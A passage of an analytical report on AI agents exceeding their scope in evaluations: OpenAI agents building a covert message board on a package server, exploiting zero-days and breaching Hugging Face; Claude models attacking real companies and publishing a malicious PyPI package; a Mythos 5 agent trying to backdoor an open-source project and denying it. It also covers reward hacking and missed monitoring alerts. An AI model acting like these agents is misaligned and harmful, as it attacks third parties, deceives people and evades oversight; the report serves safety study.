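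The high cheating rates in Ozer and Nti's experiment may partly reflect models guessing which of two incompatible instructions mattered more. The agent was told to follow the specification and also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, without either being given priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts across seven models. The conflict doesn't fully excuse the three models that cheated, because they recognised it in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time.

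It's less clear whether repeated failure leads agents to take shortcuts. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied three openly available models, using everyday stories to derive a pattern of internal activity associated with things going badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger in the turns before a hack, and weakening it moderately in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, reduced cheating. In another, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern did not predict whether a failing agent would cheat or fail honestly. Behavioural experiments support the idea less. In ImpossibleBench, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33% to 38%. Ozer and Nti found no effect of pressure that remained significant after statistical correction, and Ghosh found that a streak of failed tests did not distinguish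 attempts that ended in cheating from those that did not.

All of these coding experiments concern shortcuts within the agent's own workspace, where it can see the tests. A model that readily writes code to fit a faulty test might never search for an open management interface.

Experiments with faulty environments come closer to the cases in this report. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes coding agents that needed data from a service that refused them access. In the ordinary set-up, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 4 of 6 runs and Qwen3-32B in 3 of 6. Qwen3-8B wrote a results file anyway in 2 runs and Qwen3-32B in 3, and they must have made up the contents. When an added software layer changed how errors reached the agent, both models reported the problem in every run. The samples are tiny, but they show that an agent with no unintended route may invent an answer instead of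 stopping.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In some tasks, a necessary tool is missing or keeps failing, and the correct response is to say so. If the available tools cannot achieve the goal, a workaround counts as a failure even when it produces a result. The agent with the timestamp failed by that standard, although training had rewarded it.

Some recent results are more encouraging. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, used a model to check submissions for reward hacking and found none in the official submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were not deliberately impossible, and the paper partly attributes this result to the careful design of its prompts, tasks and environments. Models still differ widely. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan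 tested for reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range suggests that reward hacking can't be an inevitable result of making models capable, and developers' choices in training probably account for much of the difference.

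## OpenAI's shared package server and the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

On 8 May 2026, an agent could not open the Google Drive files for its spreadsheet task. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In between, agents kept returning to the internal server that supplied them with software packages through JFrog's Artifactory program.

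### Notes on the package server

The agent with the spreadsheet spent a long time looking for a way to open the files. The package server was one of the few things it could reach, so it tried to make the server fetch outside pages for it. Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, and OpenAI treats it as a vulnerability in Artifactory. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the server in the process. OpenAI's timeline puts the first such file earlier, on 20 April.

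On 12 May, another agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began to leave their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

The agents needed only the credential they already had for installing packages. By design, many separate runs shared that credential, so each run could read what the others had left. It's less clear whether OpenAI also chose to let agents write to the server. OpenAI's timeline refers to "reader" credentials, so the write access looks more like a misconfiguration or an unexamined default.

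In the first notes, the agent asked other agents for help with a missing file, even though OpenAI had meant to keep these runs separate and only its staff could repair the task. The notes look harmless because a person with a missing file would also ask colleagues, and OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool.

On 13 May, an agent that did have permission to browse the web needed the same protein file. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked there using a stranger's access token that was already public. The token's exposure was somebody else's mistake and had nothing to do with OpenAI's settings.

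### Internet and administrator access

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package server, using the kind of vulnerability the spreadsheet agent had looked for. They relied partly on information from the message board, so discoveries in one run had begun to help agents in other runs.

Agents in an unrelated workload got further on the same day. They used OpenAI's web cache, a service that gives some runs controlled access to websites, and found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further web requests. This stage relied on both a service OpenAI had provided on purpose and tokens other people had exposed by mistake. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

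ExploitGym is a security evaluation in which an agent must turn a given vulnerability in a program into a working attack and capture a flag. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server through a previously unknown vulnerability in an old part of Artifactory that renews access tokens. The flaw let them turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's, and many runs already had an ordinary one because of the earlier design choice. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. Installing the add-ons required no further vulnerability, because Artifactory lets administrators install them.

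Heavy use by agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. It reported the vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July.

The new server came online early on 6 July and kept agents off the internet for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through it by exploiting another zero-day vulnerability.

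The message board also came back. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent with only the permissions for installing packages could leave messages by creating folders and writing the text in their names. As they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Revoking the old credential could not prevent this, because it resulted from the decision to let separate runs share a server.

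The agent that started the main board on the evening of 8 July had concluded that the bug it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the output. In its first message, it asked whether anyone had an idea. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. This model had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed.

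On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI doesn't describe the weakness that allowed this, so it's impossible to classify. When one of the agents tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it went through the shared package server instead.

In another run, an agent exploited a zero-day to replace a trusted container image in the server's store with one that agents controlled. Any later run that requested the trusted image, even for an unrelated task, could have received the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

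### The intrusion

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 production servers, gain full administrative rights on at least one machine, obtain production credentials and some internal data, and download four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as a base. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Most of them had already stopped by then, because a large share of the runs had ended simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and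 colleagues could not determine.

Clear misconfigurations by OpenAI played a small part in this chain. It began with a shared credential and a shared server, both chosen by OpenAI, and continued through software flaws and through secrets that outsiders had exposed. An engineer checking every setting against OpenAI's intentions could have approved much of the May environment.

### Blocked tasks and the message board

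OpenAI looked at which ExploitGym tasks agents had discussed on the board. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed were among those 198.

| ExploitGym tasks | Number | Share of tasks discussed | Share per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 93% | 0.47% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 7% | 0.01% |

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.47 / 0.01). Because the 93% is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, however often agents mentioned it, the board covered at most about 213 tasks, only about 15 of which a model had solved.

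OpenAI calls the difficult tasks a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandboxes. The ratio is large, but it doesn't prove that blocked tasks caused the behaviour. An agent stops once it solves its task and submits the answer, while one with an unsolvable task keeps running and has more time to find the board and post. This would produce some of the gap even if failure had no effect on an agent's willingness to look for other routes. The posts also weren't independent, because agents with the same task sought each other out and formed teams, which would multiply the discussion of that task.

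The tasks that were never solved may also differ from those that were impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think about 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that were never solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models obtained some flags by another method and OpenAI counted those tasks as solved. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which vulnerability an agent had used. If it's correct, some tasks in the table's second row were blocked too.

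The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of the cause. The agent that founded the board asked for help because it had decided its task was impossible, and others gave the same reason for carrying on with the attack. Nobody has published a proper test, which would remove the impossible tasks, or add some to an evaluation that has none, and compare how many agents start probing.

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In ExploitGym, OpenAI gave them a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy, to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI charts this relationship and says that the chance of agents using the board and taking part in the attack "could rise" with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning.

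Because the developer sets the reasoning budget, comparing budgets is somewhat closer to an experiment than comparing tasks. The result is still ambiguous, since longer reasoning might make an agent more willing to leave the intended path or might only give it more time to find the board. Either way, evaluators take a risk when they combine a large budget with an impossible task.

### What the agents understood

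Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI and the contents of the main board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

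OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a small percentage ever used the board. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents on the board were not a random sample, since many had got there by looking for ways to cheat, but finding the board still seems to have greatly affected what an agent did next.

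About 95% of the participants were instances of the internal research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. This doesn't show that the research model was more likely to join, because the percentages don't account for how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

The agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face is disputed. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags before the attack started, but believed that a scorer would check their method and wanted to learn how to mislead it. OpenAI ran no such check. METR and Redwood called learning about the scorer the main reason for the attack, in a statement quoted by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

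Transcripts from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour support METR and Redwood's account, although the agents' motives overlapped. An AI model labelled 97 of the transcripts as showing an interest in the scorer, 89 as showing an interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as showing a wish to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them reasoned. Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

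These agents recognised that the route was out of bounds and took it anyway, so they did not meet the third condition in the first section. A longer list of prohibited systems would probably have done little to change their behaviour.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the prompt told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. But Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, so outsiders can't judge whether it read as a limit on what agents were allowed to do or as a rule about scoring.

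Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to interfere with Hugging Face's running machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found, and the agent that had posted the stolen credentials vetoed this as social engineering. The veto is hard to interpret because that agent evidently thought it shouldn't deceive a person by email, yet it had already helped break into a company.

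No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent reasoned, "We can notify? No user," and others decided that reporting was not their task. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, giving two OpenAI models a simple way to hand a broken task to a human had sharply reduced their cheating. Neither account of the July runs mentions a similar option.

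### How much weight the investigation can bear

The evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task comes from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. The samples show that agents often reasoned this way, but they can't give a reliable rate for all 700 participants.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could not study how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterwards. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had restricted access to after the incident, so they could not test whether changing one circumstance would change the agents'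 behaviour.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors they noticed only later, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The accounts of motive depend more on its judgement than the counts of users and messages.

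The terms of the investigation also drew criticism. OpenAI approved the questions, could remove non-public information and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Some critics argued that such a report should not be called independent, because the investigators' access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. The investigators, who took no payment beyond the credits, partly concede the point. They write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

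These reasons don't justify dismissing the report. OpenAI invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete. The early set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and the final one covers the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. The finished report also contradicts OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI would presumably have prevented that if it had full control over the text.

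### The missed warnings

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signals the company failed to act on.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator access the evening before, but the first confirmed use of their add-ons to run commands came on 29 June, so stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented it.

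OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan and attack things, so an attack on the wrong target was likely easy to mistake for normal work. That would excuse a mistake by a monitoring tool more than one by the responders, who had already found that the agents were using the package server in ways nobody had planned.

Responders got a clearer warning on 5 July. After the server failed, they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised add-ons and altered settings, and recognised that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline the same day. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. The repairs dealt with the vulnerability and the credential, but the evaluation still included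 the impossible tasks, and agents could still leave each other messages on the new server.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation, and they let the run continue.

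Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't learn its own agents were involved until a week after the attack.

OpenAI discovered the agents' activity because they had moved on to its own systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package server. The agents continued for several hours after the alert. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool, and they also broke out of a container on the server through a publicly known vulnerability. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server's store that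 anyone could read.

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they sent these to Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder.

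## Security tests left connected to the internet, 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests. That day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations. None of the models had to escape from a sandbox, because the tests were already connected to the internet.

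### The open connection

All three incidents happened during CTF challenges in environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The model did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the July review. Anthropic doesn't explain who was supposed to close the connection. It says it is handling the repairs as if it were responsible, and that Irregular is investigating separately.

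The prompts gave the model false information about its network and also failed to limit where it could look for the flag.

The models ran without cyber classifiers, as is usual in such tests. Unlike the version of o1-preview in the Docker episode, they had their ordinary safety training, so a lack of safety training can't explain what they did.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. Four of the six runs hit the same company. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and began contacting the organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

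The review also missed a case. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic came across more transcripts of tests that had been online and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

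Other developers have had similar problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and says the outlet had already linked breaches at three AI labs to a single vendor. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, identifies the Meta model as Muse Spark. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* includes Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. The OpenAI test in the first section, which apparently ended in an attack on a real website, is the same kind of case. METR (2026), however, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

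### Opus 4.7 and a company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a particular user's name. Anthropic first reported that the model had difficulty reaching this target. The September assessment adds that in one of the four runs, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. The target was evidently running for much of that time, so the task may have been impossible or just too hard for the model.

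The model then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. Irregular had unknowingly given the fictional company nearly the same name as a real company with a live website, and the model attacked the real company instead. Over the four runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the real company's server no longer responded.

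In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic tested how the model had understood the situation by cutting the transcript off at various points, inserting a question and sampling the answers. Opus 4.7 said the company was real in 89% of its answers, and said it had authorisation to access the system in 75%. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model said every time that it had no such permission. That question was leading, and Anthropic warns that wording affected the answers. Still, the model had apparently assumed it had permission because the site was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned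 the site's ownership or its own permission to attack in only 1.5% of the runs.

### Mythos 5 and the harmful package

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers only to selected customers, correctly recognised that its test network was simulated. It then found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document in which the fictional company told new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package of that name existed. The model reasoned that if it published one, the company's computers would install it and run its code.

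Anthropic isn't sure whether this was the intended solution, but considers it plausible. If it was, the model had roughly the right method but used it on the real internet instead of the test environment. So it's hard to say whether this task was blocked.

The model came close to stopping. PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups struck it as a sign of the real internet, and it reasoned that publishing the package there would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". Then it talked itself out of this. It did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security certificates on its connections, and it took the date on the systems, in 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The certificates were genuine and it really was 2026. (A language model's training data ends some time before anyone uses it, so the correct date can look to the model like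 a date in the future.)

The model spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. PyPI required an email address, and the email services required a phone number, so the model looked for money to buy one by trying credentials for payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It then published three versions of the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package within the hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

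Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. It was preparing another package when the session timed out.

The damage was limited in large part because of who happened to install the package. The model had published harmful code on PyPI, where anyone could install it, and could not control who ran it.

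Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on real systems. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the preceding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence in isolation, but something about the long run made it interpret the same evidence differently.

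The model's commitment to its plan may partly explain this. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. About 180 actions later, that share had fallen to roughly 15%, although the evidence had not weakened. The model also admitted possible harm more often (27% versus 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

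Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity. It found weak signs, which its researchers don't regard as decisive. One of their tools translates internal activity into sentences, and its output can be false.

### The internal model and its missing target

The third incident has the clearest blocked task. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was attacking its target through a gateway when the environment automatically shut the target down at its configured 24-hour limit. The model detected that the target was gone and searched for it.

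The search took it onto the real internet through the open connection. Unlike Mythos 5, it made a serious attempt to find out where it was, reasoning for about 50,000 tokens and running tests. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its old target's address belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It tried to break into several and got into one, which belonged to an unrelated company, through basic weaknesses such as credentials exposed on a web page. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely.

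Later it came across the company's name, judged that the company was real and out of scope, and stopped. In July, Anthropic called this grounds for "cautious optimism" because the newest of the three models had behaved best.

The replays weaken that argument considerably. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, as Anthropic points out, but it might also go on indefinitely. That the model stopped in the original run looks more like luck than a dependable habit.

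In other replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it could justify that conclusion. The model used the command within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was down, but in 40% of those that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real. These results agree with the ImpossibleBench results on flagging broken tasks and suggest that the offer works best early.

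### An exit that did not work

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it with the command provided, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

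In between, it kept working and found the same open path to the internet that the internal research model found. It reached a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when it used up its token allowance.

Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, largely because the model tried to stop. That seems partly fair, but a model that can't end its run could do nothing, or repeat that the task is broken. This one treated the failed command as a reason to look for other machines, and only about 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned that those machines might belong to someone else.

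### The UK institute's tests, with deliberate access

The UK's AISI connected a security test to the internet deliberately, not through misconfiguration. Between 25 and 28 July, it gave seven models a CTF exercise on two *cyber ranges*, which are imitation corporate networks, in 122 total runs. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* explains that AISI wanted agents to be able to find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI had not told them what they were forbidden to do online.

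In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs, so both GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in a single run.

These totals are a poor basis for comparing the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI's report does not establish that AISI tested both models under matching conditions. The 19 actions also weren't independent, since most came from a few connected chains of behaviour and a single Mythos 5 agent accounted for much of the total.

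That agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. After its first attempts at the exercise failed, it searched the internet for anything related. The name of one project matched a word in the exercise's theme, and another developer's email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. Neither developer had any connection with AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install an update of the project's software, and that it could take over the machine by tampering with the update.

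The agent offered the project its code along with a real bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for itself. The maintainer rejected the contribution. Agents also sent files to the developers under false identities, and some of the files were harmful.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with several internet services and used them to make its attack tools reachable from outside, but aimed the tools at the target inside the range. This was an unsanctioned use of other companies' services, but much less serious than attacking a stranger's software. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details for its own account so that other agents on the same exercise could use them, and agents in later runs did. This connected separate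 runs through a place they could all reach, as had happened on OpenAI's package server.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed a test machine connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and contained the incident within about an hour. Nothing escaped from AISI's sandbox, and no agent tried to escape. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

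### Operational failure or alignment failure

In its July post, Anthropic argued that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Alignment* here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. The company argued that because it had told the models they had no internet access, they reasonably mistook real systems for the simulated ones they were supposed to attack.

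The false statement that there was no internet access excuses some of what the models did. When a trusted source has said this and a website still responds, it is sensible to guess at first that the site is an imitation. Security exercises often include realistic details, so looking convincing is little evidence that a site is real. Mythos 5 and the internal model both started with this guess, and a careful human might also have believed it for a while.

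The false statement about the internet explains much less of what the two Opus models did. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. In its reasoning, the early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. Both seem to have assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. The prompt didn't define the scope, which helps to explain that assumption.

Anthropic's researchers edited the record just before a harmful step, replayed it, and counted how often the model still took that step. The results give some idea of what would have changed the models' behavior.

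| Model | Information added | Replays in which the model still acted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | none | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | none | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | stronger signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
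| Mythos 5 | a plain statement that the host is on the public internet | 0% |

The Opus 4.7 figures count any action against the real company, including reading public pages, while the Mythos 5 figures count steps towards publishing the package, so the two models' rates aren't comparable. More proof that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7's rate, but a clear prohibition did. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that misunderstood its permissions, and a better prompt would probably have prevented most of the harm.

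The Mythos 5 results are worse. The stronger signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If a false belief had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made the model go ahead less often. Only an explicit statement stopped it from uploading the package to the real registry, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of the replays.

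Anthropic had already made an exception for Mythos 5 in July, writing that, whatever the model believed about its environment, the lengths it went to in publishing the package "fall short of ideal behavior". This concession is larger than it sounds, because an exercise in hacking a fictional company does not ordinarily involve looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The model had also written that the plan would be wrong if the internet were real, so it needed a better reason to go ahead than an unfamiliar certificate and a date.

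Anthropic's position shifted over the following weeks. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By 9 September, it was saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the models' behaviour to *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

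AISI's tests support the revised view, at least for Mythos 5. AISI wanted its agents to use the internet and had no reason to tell them they lacked access, yet Mythos 5 still attacked strangers. In one passage quoted by iTnews, the agent reasoned that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". The Mythos 5 agent in Anthropic's test had got this wrong. AISI's agent got it right but found a different justification, deciding that the developers were part of the exercise.

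AISI later replayed its own incident by giving Mythos 5 a summary of the work so far, and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that the edits did not lower the attack rate, and that the model often agreed an attack would be harmful before carrying it out. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's separate replays of the same incident, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

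A plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays but a similar one failed in AISI's, and the position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the newest output, immediately before the model's next step, while AISI put the information in a summary of earlier work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. If it's right, a rule given once at the start of a 30-hour run may have lost much of its effect by the time it matters.

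The best argument for calling the incidents operational is that none of them would have happened if Irregular's environments had been offline. The Next Web similarly describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". The shared vendor explains why the connection was open all four times, but not what the models did with it, which varied considerably. The harm required both an open connection and a model that would use it against strangers, so it isn't very helpful to ask which failure the incidents were "closer to". Engineers can close a connection much faster than they can retrain a model, which is a good reason to start there, but closing it doesn't correct the model's behavior in other environments.

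Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusions, although its September assessment is more critical of its own models than the July post was. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check that part. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation.

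According to the September assessment, Anthropic had prepared some deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the version without the tasks and now calls removing them a mistake.

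It has since resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through, using a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The scores come from simulated scenarios judged by another model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that use of out-of-bounds resources in a deliberately weakened sandbox fell from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, though later versions have changed in other ways too.

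## Agents with access to production systems

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The agent was doing routine work for its owner, not taking part in an experiment. It was working in *staging*, a separate test copy that engineers usually keep so that mistakes don't harm the *production* system, which real users depend on.

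### A deletion that took nine seconds

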